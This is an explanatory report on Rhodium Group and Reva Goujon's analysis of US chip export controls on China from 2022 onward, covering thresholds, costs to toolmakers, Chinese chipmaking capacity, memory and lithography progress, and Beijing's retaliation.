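# Reva Goujon and Rhodium Group on US Chip Controls and China's Response

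## Reva Goujon and the October 2022 chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful computer chips and the machines that make them. It did this through export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. Reva Goujon, a director in the China practice of the research firm Rhodium Group, has analysed the October 2022 controls and Beijing's responses ever since, mostly with co-authors. Much of that work goes back to an idea in Rhodium Group's October 2022 note *Freeze-in-Place*, that Washington meant to stop China's chip industry from advancing any further.

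Goujon studied government and security policy. She joined Stratfor, a publisher of geopolitical intelligence, in 2004, according to the firm's *Reva Goujon* (2022). She rose to vice president of global analysis, leading a worldwide team of analysts and the firm's forecasting and scenario planning. She then became managing director and head of strategic intelligence at Martin+Crumpton Group, a risk consultancy. By autumn 2022 she was at Rhodium Group, which had hired her as a senior manager to lead its work with corporate clients.

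Rhodium's China practice sells research and advice to companies and governments, and also works for think tanks and philanthropies. Its corporate clients must plan around rules that change every year, so the chip notes deal largely with what a rule will cost and what regulators will do next. Rhodium prepared the October 2022 note with Jan-Peter Kleinhans of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank, relying on him for the engineering. A year later, Goujon and Kleinhans (2023) reviewed the revised rules in *All In*.

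### Chips, factories and the reach of US law

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. The industry names nodes in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means that more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, fit on the same area of silicon. Transistors lay flat on the silicon, in a planar design, down to about 22nm. In most later nodes, part of the transistor stands up from the surface like a fin, so the design is called FinFET. A factory needs new tools and skills to move from planar to FinFET production.

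Many companies design chips but don't make them. They send their designs to a foundry, a factory that manufactures for others, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China. Foundries buy their equipment from a small group of suppliers. The Dutch firm ASML dominates lithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon. Other machines lay down thin films of material or inspect the result. The American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are among the largest equipment sellers. A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that they can cut everyone else off.

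AI accelerators are chips built for the calculations used to train and run AI. The usual example in 2022 was Nvidia's A100, which Nvidia designs in the United States and TSMC makes in Taiwan. US export controls ordinarily cover goods that leave the United States, but the foreign direct product rule extends them to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. If a Chinese company designs a powerful accelerator with American design software and asks TSMC to manufacture it, TSMC needs a US licence to deliver the chips, although neither company is American.

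### What "freeze in place" means

The White House announced the change in thinking behind the rules three weeks before they came out. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, dropped the older "sliding scale" approach, under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, then told industry on behalf of BIS that the country would seek "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

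According to Rhodium's note, the rules pursue that lead in manufacturing by trying to freeze China's semiconductor industry in place "by targeting chokepoints in semiconductor design software and manufacturing equipment". They are meant to hold Chinese factories at their existing level of technology by withholding what they need to upgrade.

A policy of slowing a rival works if each advance takes longer. A freeze is meant to stop the advances altogether, and if it holds, the American lead grows without further action as everyone else moves on. Trade could continue under a freeze. Chinese factories could still make older chips, and Chinese firms could still buy American chips below the limits. Rhodium Group noted that some US policymakers wanted those sales to continue because they would keep China dependent. Chinese firms could also order fairly advanced chips from abroad. Martin Chorzempa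 of the Peterson Institute for International Economics pointed out to Schneider, in *US-China Chip War with the Chip Avengers*, that BIS had applied the new foreign direct product rules only to AI chips and supercomputers, so by his reading TSMC could still make 14nm chips for Chinese customers.

Chorzempa also thought "freeze" was too mild. Chinese firms could already make logic chips at 14 to 16nm and memory at the level of the new limits, so he thought Washington was trying to roll back existing capabilities. In the same discussion, Goujon had also noted that BIS could have drawn the line below 10nm or 5nm, and said its choice of a level where China was already developing chips seemed "very intentional". Chorzempa has a point about the effect, because a factory that already runs at 14nm needs spare parts and visiting engineers, and a rule that takes those away makes it worse over time.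 But "freeze" fits the larger number of factories that had not yet reached the line. The word is Rhodium's, while BIS's rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), cites nuclear and missile design, military AI and mass surveillance as reasons for the controls. Kendler insisted that BIS had kept them narrow to spare ordinary commerce.

### Four aims in one package

Rhodium found four aims in the rules. One was to freeze chip manufacturing in China, and another was to slow the country's progress in high-performance computing with possible military uses. To slow computing progress, BIS restricted accelerators, the computers that contain them, and the related software and know-how. The word is "slow" for computing and "freeze" for manufacturing because a country that cannot buy the best chips can still combine weaker ones, while a factory without the right tools has fewer alternatives.

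For the factories, BIS set a separate limit for each of three kinds of chip:

| Kind of chip | What it does | Controls apply to factories in China making |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Computes | 16/14nm or below, or any non-planar transistor |
| NAND memory | Stores data with the power off, in stacked layers of cells | 128 layers or more |
| DRAM memory | Holds the data a processor is working on | 18nm half-pitch or less (half the distance between repeating lines of the circuit) |

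Anyone who knowingly sends an American tool or component to such a factory needs a licence. Kendler explained that exporters who do not know what level the factory works at also need one. US citizens, permanent residents and anyone on US soil need a licence to help these factories, even to service a machine with no American parts. BIS also restricted components that Chinese firms would need to build their own chipmaking tools. It would normally refuse applications, but promised a case-by-case review for factories in China owned by American or allied companies.

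The remaining two aims Rhodium identified concern enforcement and allies. BIS maintains an Unverified List of foreign companies whose use of American goods it has been unable to check. Under the new procedure, a listed company had 60 days to show that its use was not military. If it failed, it could expect to be moved to the Entity List, whose members can receive controlled American items only under licence. BIS added 31 names to the Unverified List at once, including the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura. This shifted the burden of proof from an understaffed agency to the Chinese companies. As for allies, BIS cut off 28 Chinese organisations linked to supercomputing from many foreign-made goods as well as American ones. Rhodium read this as a warning of what would follow if partner governments did not write similar controls themselves. Goujon summarised the message to them as "follow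 suit or else" on Schneider's podcast.

### What the controls would cost American toolmakers

Rhodium Group estimated that US equipment makers would lose between $1.4 billion and $3 billion in sales a year, or 9% to 19% of their sales in China and 3% to 6% worldwide. If Washington extended the controls to foreign-owned factories in China, chiefly those of the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, the loss would rise to between $4.6 billion and $5.2 billion.

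The ranges come from two methods, which Rhodium Group set out in an appendix. One starts with the $16.2 billion of goods that Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Teradyne together sold in China in a year. Chinese-owned factories working at 22nm or below had 8.8% of the country's manufacturing capacity, and applying that share to the revenue gives an estimated loss of $1.4 billion. Including foreign-owned factories raises the share to 32% and the loss to $5.2 billion.

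The other method starts with the factories' equipment spending. SEMI, the equipment industry's trade association, expected Chinese-owned factories at 22nm or below to spend $5.1 billion on equipment in 2022 and $4.6 billion in 2023. Rhodium multiplied these sums by the American firms' market share, about 60% judging by the results, and got losses of $3.1 billion and $2.8 billion. The same calculation for Chinese-owned and foreign-owned factories together gives $4.6 billion and $4.7 billion.

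The spending method gives twice the loss that the revenue method does for Chinese-owned factories. These factories were expanding fast, and tools for advanced nodes cost more, so they accounted for 24% of equipment spending in 2022 with only 8.8% of capacity. The revenue method doesn't account for this, which makes $3 billion a better guess than $1.4 billion for the rules as BIS wrote them.

Both methods use a cut-off of 22nm, although the rule's threshold is 16/14nm. Rhodium chose 22nm because it is the last planar node, so a factory there can upgrade only by moving to FinFET, which crosses the threshold. The model therefore estimates the value of upgrades that will not happen. It probably overestimates the loss a little, because a factory that stays at 22nm can still buy tools for its existing work, and the model counts all those sales as lost.

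Rhodium listed its omissions, most of which push the other way. Its analysts did not model a wave of new Entity List additions with the foreign direct product rule attached, which they thought could put billions more at risk. They also left out chemicals and other materials, which sell alongside the tools and for which China was the world's second-largest market, as well as the cost of moving supply chains and the rise in memory prices that would follow if production in China faltered. Nor did they account for suppliers' caution. The same machine can often serve a 14nm line and a 22nm line, and a nervous supplier may refuse both. Companies' comments to the government raised the same worry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reports a warning that firms would "over-comply" and hold back legitimate exports, but gives no estimate of the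 effect.

The toolmakers' losses could be smaller than Rhodium estimated because the estimate omits their order backlogs of a year or more, which meant they could sell the machines barred from China to factories elsewhere. The estimate also covers only tools, not chips. Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that Nvidia had warned the limits on chips could affect about $400 million of sales to China in a single quarter. Four such quarters would total $1.6 billion, more than Rhodium's low estimate for all the toolmakers together.

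### How Nvidia's A800 became legal, then illegal

Nvidia did not lose the whole sum, because the 2022 rule had a gap in it. Bureau of Industry and Security restricted a chip only if it passed two tests at once:

- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and
- its computing power came to 4,800 or more, where computing power means trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

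Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers a chip processes. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying operations per second by bit length adjusts for this. BIS gave the example of 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits, which both come to 4,800.

The A100 scores 4,992, equivalent to 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and transfers data at 600 gigabytes per second. It passed both tests, so Nvidia could not sell it to China without a licence. Within about a month Chinese server makers were advertising the A800, the same chip with its transfer rate cut to 400 gigabytes per second. Its computing power was still 4,992. Because the rule required both conditions, the A800 was legal. (Rhodium's own summary of the rule, in the appendix, mentioned only the transfer rate, which was the half that Nvidia designed around.)

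Training a large AI model spreads the work over thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. An industry analyst told Lee that the A800 was clearly a downgrade for data centres of that kind. BIS came to think the difference was too small. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) quotes the agency's judgement that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

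In October 2023 BIS therefore dropped the transfer rate altogether. It kept computing power, now under the name total processing performance, and added performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needs a licence, which BIS will normally refuse for China, if

- its total processing performance is 4,800 or more, or
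- its total processing performance is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 5.92 or more.

The A800's 4,992 was enough to ban it under the first of these conditions. It also met the second. The A100 and A800 have an area of 826 square millimetres, so their density is 4,992 divided by 826, or 6.04, just above the limit BIS had set.

Density matters for chips that do not exist yet. Imagine Nvidia cutting the A100 design in half, so that each piece has a performance of 2,496 on 413 square millimetres. Neither half reaches 4,800, and a buyer could simply order twice as many. But the density of each half is still 6.04, so the rule covers them. A plain reduction of the performance limit to 1,600 would also have done this, at the price of sweeping in gaming chips and old data-centre chips that, in CSET's reading, the government had no wish to control. The figures of Goujon and Kleinhans show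 how the tests sort real products:

| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Sale to China after October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 19.45 | Licence needed, on both tests |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Licence needed, on both tests |
| AMD MI250 | 5,792 | 3.76 | Licence needed, on performance alone |
| Google TPUv4 | 4,400 | 7.81 | Licence needed, on density |
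| Nvidia L40 | 2,896 | 4.76 | Seller must notify BIS first |
| Nvidia V100 | 2,000 | 2.45 | Free |

Goujon and Kleinhans also mark the TPUv4 as over the 4,800 limit, which must be a mistake. The L40 falls into a band just below the limits, where the seller has to notify BIS and the government has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. Goujon and Kleinhans took this as a message to designers not to make another chip for China, because the limits could change again. The rules were due to take effect in mid-November, but Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia had to apply them at once to the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S.

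### Rhodium's forecasts a year later

In its 2022 note, Rhodium told clients to "get ready for more controls". In January 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) extended the rules to Macau. The October 2023 package ran to more than 400 pages. Besides the new thresholds, BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) lists a worldwide licence requirement for chip sales to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries elsewhere, and the addition of two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries to the Entity List. Rhodium had warned clients against assuming that BIS was too short of staff to follow through, and BIS revised its thresholds within about a year.

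The more expensive prediction did not come true in that time. Rhodium had called it "highly plausible" that Washington would extend the controls to leading foreign-owned factories in China, the scenario behind its estimate of $4.6-5.2 billion in losses. In October 2023 BIS instead gave American and allied companies a temporary licence for some equipment items until the end of 2025, so that they could look for suppliers outside China. Goujon and Kleinhans saw the Korean firms and TSMC as still exposed, with a deadline, so the loss Rhodium had estimated remained only a threat.

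Rhodium correctly predicted that the US Treasury would oversee a new system for screening American investments in Chinese technology, which the government introduced in August 2023. This was a safe prediction because the White House was already working on the plan when Rhodium wrote the note.

Pressure on allies came sooner than the firm expected. It had told clients in a note that partners who held back might face more pressure after the 2024 presidential election. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls during 2023, with the Dutch controls starting on 1 September. Weeks later, Washington claimed authority over certain foreign-made lithography machines, even those with no American content, unless the exporting country had equivalent rules. This included older models that the Dutch had not restricted. Goujon told Jaramillo, in *The latest U.S. chip export controls*, that this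 went beyond harmonising the two countries' rules. The disagreement supports another of the firm's expectations in the note, that partners would be reluctant to match the American restrictions in full.

The note's view that Beijing had few ways to retaliate is harder to defend, and so is the word "freeze". Shortly before the new rules came out, Huawei had released a phone with a 7nm-class processor from SMIC, more advanced than the 16/14nm threshold. Goujon did not think the phone had prompted the 400 pages of new rules, which must have been nearly finished by then. But she described their purpose differently from the 2022 note. She told Jaramillo that US officials did not expect to stop China from making advanced chips, and that making the work slower and less efficient might be "good enough" for them.

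## What Chinese chipmakers can still make

Huawei's phone showed that a Chinese foundry could make chips more advanced than the limit Washington set in 2022. It did not show that China was self-sufficient in chips. Self-sufficiency can mean supplying most of the chips the country uses, making advanced chips at any cost, or making chips without foreign machines. SMIC made the phone's advanced processor with imported lithography machines, at a time when Chinese firms supplied only a small part of home demand.

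### The turn to older chips

In *Running on Ice*, Kleinhans, Goujon and colleagues (March 2023) expected Chinese chipmakers and their state backers to invest in legacy chips because the October 2022 rules restricted advanced ones. Legacy chips are made on older process nodes, roughly 28nm and above. They manage power, read sensors and control motors in cars, appliances and medical devices. Many gain nothing from smaller transistors, and a 90nm chip can be state of the art in its own market.

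China already had about 30% of the world's capacity at 50-180nm. Over the next three to five years, new factories there would add 900,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month, compared with 1.1 million added elsewhere. The note puts China's share at 35% if all those factories open, but the totals in its chart, 3.54 million wafers a month in China and 7.16 million elsewhere, give 33%. American chip designers had few alternatives at home, because most older capacity in the United States belongs to firms such as Texas Instruments that make only their own designs.

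Of the three markets the note examines, microcontrollers, tiny computers that each run one device, looked the most open to Chinese chipmakers. Five foreign suppliers held 82% of the $20 billion market in 2021, but the Chinese firm GigaDevice sold chips that were often interchangeable with those of Europe's STMicroelectronics. When STMicroelectronics' delivery times reached a year during the pandemic, GigaDevice's microcontroller revenue rose from $122 million to $363 million in one year.

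The car chip market is harder to enter. A supplier must pass safety certification and guarantee its chips for years, and carmakers tolerate about ten defective parts per billion. Chinese car chips mostly controlled seats, water pumps and lights. Still, Chinese brands had more than 80% of China's electric car market, and an electric car contains over $1,000 worth of chips, about three times as much as a conventional one.

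Phone processors fall far below the performance limits in the US rules, but they need the smallest transistors available. UNISOC, a Chinese designer, raised its share of the world market from under 3% in 2019 to over 10% in 2022 while relying on TSMC to make its best chip.

Chinese firms made only about 7% of the chips China consumed, against an official target of 70% by 2025. A year later, Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice* quoted 12% for 2023, or 23% including foreign-owned factories in China. The two estimates come from different sources, so they don't show a trend, but both are far below 70%. The share also varied widely by product. Chinese firms met over 80% of domestic demand for LEDs, 23% for power chips and about 10% for car chips.

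### Is China making too many legacy chips?

*Thin Ice*, published in May 2024, examined the fear that China's new factories would flood the world with cheap chips. Rhodium Group defined overcapacity as factories running well below about 80% of capacity and kept going by state investment. By that definition the data was inconclusive, because capacity utilization at SMIC and its main Chinese rivals was moving towards the global average. But there were warning signs. Chinese foundries spent far more on new plant relative to sales than foreign competitors did, and their low prices had reportedly forced rivals to cut prices by 10% to 30%.

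The United States had several possible remedies, none of them simple. It already charged a 25% tariff on Chinese chips, but most chips arrive inside finished goods, so Washington would have to tax those goods. Rhodium thought it would most likely do this on national security grounds, which is quicker than proving unfair pricing. Cybersecurity bans would be faster still. From December 2027, an existing law will stop federal agencies from buying products with chips from the main Chinese makers. Export controls are poorly suited to the problem because they stop Chinese factories from buying American tools, but American firms can still buy Chinese chips.

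The forecast of rapid growth has held up well. *Thin Ice* cited a projection that China would have 39% of legacy capacity by 2027. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put China's share of production at 40% in 2025, up from 32% in 2023, and expect the country to have about half of world capacity by 2030.

The glut has yet to appear at SMIC, which used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices (James 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). In the third quarter, 90.8% of its revenue came from China (Ma 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). That fits the bet Rhodium attributed to Chinese chipmakers in 2024, that domestic demand would absorb the new factories' output. But SMIC's figures include its advanced lines and come from the middle of an AI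 boom, so they don't show what will happen to plain 28nm chips when demand falls. Goujon and colleagues still warn of overcapacity.

### How older machines reach 7nm

In lithography, shorter wavelengths of light print finer lines. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and export controls keep them out of China. Chinese factories use immersion machines, the most advanced type that works with the older deep ultraviolet light (DUV). These machines print 28nm-class features in one exposure, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

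In multi-patterning, a factory prints finer features by splitting the pattern for one layer of the chip into several coarser patterns and printing them one after another, each in the gaps left by the last. Every pass has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, so the machine's alignment error limits how small the features can get. The extra passes also take time, cost money and create more chances for a mistake.

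The US and Dutch governments both used alignment error to decide which ASML machines to restrict, but they chose different limits. Goujon and Kleinhans compared them in *All In*:

| ASML machine | Released | Alignment error, at most | Under US controls | Under Dutch controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1965Ci | 2013 | 2.5nm | No | No |
| NXT:1970Ci | 2013 | 2.0nm | Yes | No |
| NXT:1980Di | 2015 | 1.6nm | Yes | No |
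| NXT:2000i | 2018 | 1.4nm | Yes | Yes |

The Dutch limit was 1.5nm. Washington set its limit at 2.4nm for factories making advanced chips, which also covered two older models. Goujon and Kleinhans thought the two governments might well agree about what SMIC could do with DUV machines but differed over how far to go to slow it down. The Dutch side could argue that any competent manufacturer can reach 14nm and even 7nm with DUV, so a ban on older models would always have gaps. Critics of the American approach would have drawn the line at 5nm, where production depends much more clearly on EUV.

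TSMC's first 7nm processes, in 2018 and 2019, used DUV without any EUV, and in 2019 alone Apple sold more than 116 million phones with processors made that way. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro therefore broke no technical barrier in 2023. It showed that SMIC could repeat TSMC's work under sanctions, but not what doing so cost. *Thin Ice* counts the phone as a prediction come true. That is generous, because *Running on Ice* had said that Chinese phone makers could not escape their dependence on foreign foundries for leading-edge chips.

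SMIC has not moved far since. "Freeze" was the wrong word for 14nm, but it fairly describes SMIC's position at 7nm so far. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a newer Huawei processor that has more tightly packed transistors but is still in the 7nm class and well behind foreign rivals in efficiency. Goujon and colleagues think SMIC cannot go below 7nm without losing many more chips to defects, while TSMC and Samsung are moving most of their advanced capacity to 2nm and below.

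### Why AI chips are harder than phone chips

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. It falls as chips get larger, because a single defect ruins more silicon. Goujon and Kleinhans illustrated this with two chips that TSMC made at 7nm with DUV. Apple's A13 phone processor measures 98.48 square millimetres and Nvidia's A100 measures 826. About 600 A13s fit on a 12-inch wafer, but only 66 A100s. If 20 random defects each ruin a different chip, 97% of the A13s (580) still work, but only 70% of the A100s (46).

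The standard simple formula for yield is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip, D is the number of defects per unit of area and e is about 2.718. A 12-inch wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so 20 defects make D about 0.00028 per square millimetre. For the A13, A × D is 0.028 and the yield is again 97%. For the A100 it is 0.234, which gives a yield of 79%, or 52 good chips instead of 46.

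The formula gives more working A100s for two reasons. Sixty-six large rectangular chips cover only 77% of a round wafer, so on average four or five of the 20 defects will land on unused silicon. Some of the others will hit a chip that another defect has already ruined, which spares one or two more chips. Goujon and Kleinhans offered their numbers as a rough illustration, and their conclusion still holds.

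The gap in yield between small and large chips widens as defects increase. With 100 defects on the wafer, the formula gives a yield of 87% for the phone chip and 31% for the A100. A foundry that relies on many exposures could therefore make phone processors at a tolerable cost and still struggle to make AI accelerators. It can get around the problem by making an accelerator as several small pieces, called chiplets, and joining them afterwards. Goujon and Kleinhans noted that SMIC and its partners were already working on this, and that US controls were aimed less at joining chips than at printing them.

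### Huawei's accelerators and the memory they need

Goujon and colleagues estimate that in 2027 China will have enough processor silicon for between 1.2 million and more than 6 million of Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators. The low figure assumes their most pessimistic yield and that Ascend gets a quarter of China's 7nm capacity, while the high figure assumes a 50% yield and half the capacity. The high figure is at least five times the low one, and doubling the capacity accounts for only a factor of two, so the pessimistic yield must be about 20% or less.

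Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the four quarters to autumn 2025, so China's best case for 2027 only matches what one American company had already done, and with less efficient chips. TSMC's capacity below 7nm is more than 11 times what Huawei and SMIC have at 7nm. Huawei also has to share SMIC's 7nm lines, which fifteen Chinese chip companies want to use (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*).

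Memory may limit Chinese chipmakers more than processors do. An advanced accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung have about 85% of the market, and the American firm Micron has the rest. US controls now ban HBM sales to China, so Huawei will need a Chinese supplier once its stockpile runs out. Goujon and colleagues point to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which aimed to mass-produce the HBM3 generation in 2026, but they consider its ability to do so unproven.

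As of late November 2026, no Chinese maker had HBM in volume production, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. Huawei ships accelerators with HBM under its own name but has not identified the manufacturer, so it is hard to know how long the supply will last. It also plans to present an HBM design with twice as many data connections per unit of area as the Korean chips now in mass production, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* reports that the presentation will be at a chip design conference in February 2027, where CXMT will also show research. A good design does not amount to a working production line, so the doubts in the 2026 report still look right. Huawei has nonetheless moved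 its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, Ma (2026) reported in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*.

CXMT is doing much better in ordinary DRAM. Goujon and colleagues place it two to three years behind the leaders and put its share of world capacity at over 16%, up from 10% in 2024. The AI boom helped CXMT because the big three moved production to HBM, which made ordinary memory scarce and raised prices.

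Rhodium was most wrong about YMTC, a NAND memory maker. *Running on Ice* said the controls had knocked the company "out of the competitive 3D NAND flash memory market", where it had held almost 5% of sales. It argued that a $7 billion rescue would do little because money could not replace American tools. Within eight months, Goujon and Kleinhans were citing a new YMTC chip as evidence of how fast China was moving. In early 2026 the company had 13% of the market.

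According to the 2026 report, YMTC recovered by turning to Chinese toolmakers, which have reportedly supplied more than half of its equipment. NAND makers gain capacity by stacking layers, which depends mostly on deposition and etching machines, and Chinese versions of these are relatively good. NAND makers need advanced lithography much less than SMIC does, so the 2023 argument that money cannot buy missing tools may still hold for SMIC.

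### Replacing the machines

Foreign companies still supply about three quarters of the chipmaking equipment sold in China. But Goujon and colleagues found that in the seven quarters after mid-2024, sales by the five largest Chinese toolmakers grew by an average of 36% a year, while sales by the five largest foreign toolmakers fell by 3% a year. Naura, which makes almost everything except lithography machines, overtook KLA and Tokyo Electron in China at the end of 2025.

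Lithography is the exception, although that may be changing. The Straits Times (July 2026) reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* that a Shanghai company is leading the effort. Planned output is about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong, according to James's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (2026). SMEE, a rival Shanghai toolmaker, claims to source over 90% of its lithography systems' key components domestically, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026).

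Even if all 25 machines arrive and work, they will not replace the imported ones soon. Chiu (2026) notes in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions* that China relies on 343 DUV machines for advanced chipmaking, and he judges the new Chinese models not yet ready for production. The imported machines also need regular servicing. Under the 2023 rules, ASML could still service machines in factories that made only legacy chips, but the company and its customers had to verify that none of the equipment was used for advanced production.

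The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would go much further by pressing the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing restricted machines in Chinese factories or selling parts for them. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that allies would have 150 days to match the American rules, and that lawmakers want to pass the measure with the annual defence bill before the end of 2026. JPMorgan estimates that the restrictions could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. Goujon and colleagues expect that unserviced machines would deteriorate and eventually fail. SMIC and CXMT would suffer most, and YMTC less because it has replaced more of its foreign tools.

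### Did the controls speed China up?

ASML calls the MATCH Act a bad idea that would speed up the development of Chinese equipment, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The company has a financial interest in opposing the act, since China accounts for about 20% of its sales this year, but Rhodium Group reported in 2024 that the Dutch and German governments were making the same argument against wider controls. Rhodium's analysts also wrote that the controls had already accelerated Beijing's self-reliance policies.

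Toolmaking provides good evidence for this. A chipmaker that can buy the best foreign machine has little reason to risk an unproven Chinese one. The threat of being cut off gives it a reason, and the toolmaker gets a paying customer who can help it fix the machine's faults. YMTC is the clearest case. The controls also gave SMIC customers who might otherwise have gone to TSMC.

Beijing was already trying to build up its chip industry before the US controls. It set up its main chip investment fund in 2014 and adopted the 70% target a year later. After the first controls, foreign toolmakers' sales in China boomed in 2023 and early 2024, so Chinese factories were still buying foreign equipment while they could. Faster progress in tools has also not yet led to an abundance of advanced chips. The controls have probably sped up the replacement of foreign machines while holding down the output of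 AI accelerators, so both sides of the debate can point to real results.

ASML thinks cutting off servicing would push China to develop its own machines sooner. Chiu argues instead that American and allied servicing speeds up China's progress, and that Washington could act against it under existing rules. The effect of a ban depends largely on when the Chinese lithography machines become reliable. In June 2026, a month before the news of mass production, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did not expect them at commercial scale until the mid-2030s. If that forecast is still roughly right, Chinese factories could lose years of advanced production under a servicing ban, but they would lose far less if the new machines work well by 2028.

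## How China can strike back

If Washington stops the servicing of Chinese chip factories, Beijing could restrict materials that the toolmakers need. Goujon and colleagues name tungsten, molybdenum and rare-earth magnets as candidates, and call the MATCH Act a flashpoint in US-China negotiations. In October 2022, by contrast, Rhodium Group told clients that Beijing had "few retaliatory options".

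Beijing's leverage in retaliating is the harm it can do to others minus the harm it does to itself. If China stops selling a metal, foreign factories run short, but Chinese exporters lose sales and their customers start looking for other suppliers. Threatening to stop sales does China much less harm. When a threat works, Beijing gets its concession and keeps its customers, although it has to carry out a threat now and then for others to take the next one seriously.

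### Why Rhodium expected caution

Rhodium argued in 2022 that China could restrict exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, but that this would push buyers towards other suppliers. Europe was then rushing to replace Russian energy, which Rhodium took as a warning to Beijing that using raw materials as a weapon hurts the exporter in the long run.

Rhodium also thought China's economy was too weak for a serious fight. The country needed exports, foreign investment and American technology, which helped explain why it was complying with US sanctions on Russia. China had laws to punish companies that obey foreign sanctions, but using them would force multinationals to choose between the American and Chinese markets.

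The firm therefore expected Beijing to respond in small steps. China's merger regulator could hold up technology deals, officials could make it harder for American firms to operate in China, and the state could press Chinese companies to drop American suppliers. Beijing could also restrict American farm goods, with a presidential election coming.

Goujon made much the same case on Schneider's podcast. She said retaliation would underline China's unreliability at a time of "extreme economic weakness", and that China had so far used its sanctions laws only against targets with little business there. But she saw a "real risk" if Beijing went after American firms that were exposed in China and faced Chinese competitors. She also warned that pushing China "toward an existential crisis" could have big effects, and thought this worried partners such as Japan.

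### Micron, gallium and the verdict of 2023

Beijing's first big move, against the American memory maker Micron, fitted the forecast. On 31 March 2023 China's internet regulator announced a security review of the company in a notice that gave very little detail, as DigiChina's *Targeting U.S. Chip Firm Micron, China’s Cybersecurity Reviews Continue to Evolve* (2023) pointed out. On 21 May the regulator ruled that Micron had failed the review, according to RUSI's *China’s Micron Ban*. Weerasekara and Lin (2023), in *China steps up response to US chip moves but economic reality limits*, reported that the ban covered critical infrastructure projects and that analysts expected the weak economy to keep Beijing from going much further.

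The ban did China little harm, because Samsung and SK Hynix make the same kinds of memory and YMTC was improving its own. It was also unlikely to change minds in Washington. One interpretation, from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore, is that Beijing wanted to show resolve more than to cause damage.

China's restrictions on minerals were more effective. In July 2023 China responded to the chip controls by restricting gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, as Combs (2025) told a US commission. It later restricted graphite, which is used in batteries. Between 2022 and 2024, China's gallium exports fell by 36% and its germanium exports by 42%, according to Chou, of the Hudson Institute. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands suffered most.

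In late 2023 Goujon and Kleinhans nevertheless concluded that retaliation "did little to temper" American controls on technology and investment. Washington and its allies had kept adding controls, and China's mineral restrictions had encouraged the G7 countries to reduce their dependence on it. Meanwhile Beijing was loosening its rules on cross-border data to reassure foreign investors, the kind of trade-off Rhodium had predicted.

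That verdict came only months after China restricted gallium and germanium exports, and no one can know what Washington would have done without the restrictions. But based on that first year, the 2022 forecast looked sound.

*The Clawback* (Goujon and Bouchaud, 2025) returns to merger reviews, another part of the forecast, and describes a growing American effort to force Chinese owners out of strategic companies and infrastructure. When the Hong Kong group CK Hutchison agreed to sell 43 ports, including two on the Panama Canal, to investors led by BlackRock, Goujon and Bouchaud thought Beijing might use its anti-monopoly law against the $22.8 billion deal. They also expected Beijing to tighten its rules on Chinese investment abroad to keep assets that Chinese companies had already bought.

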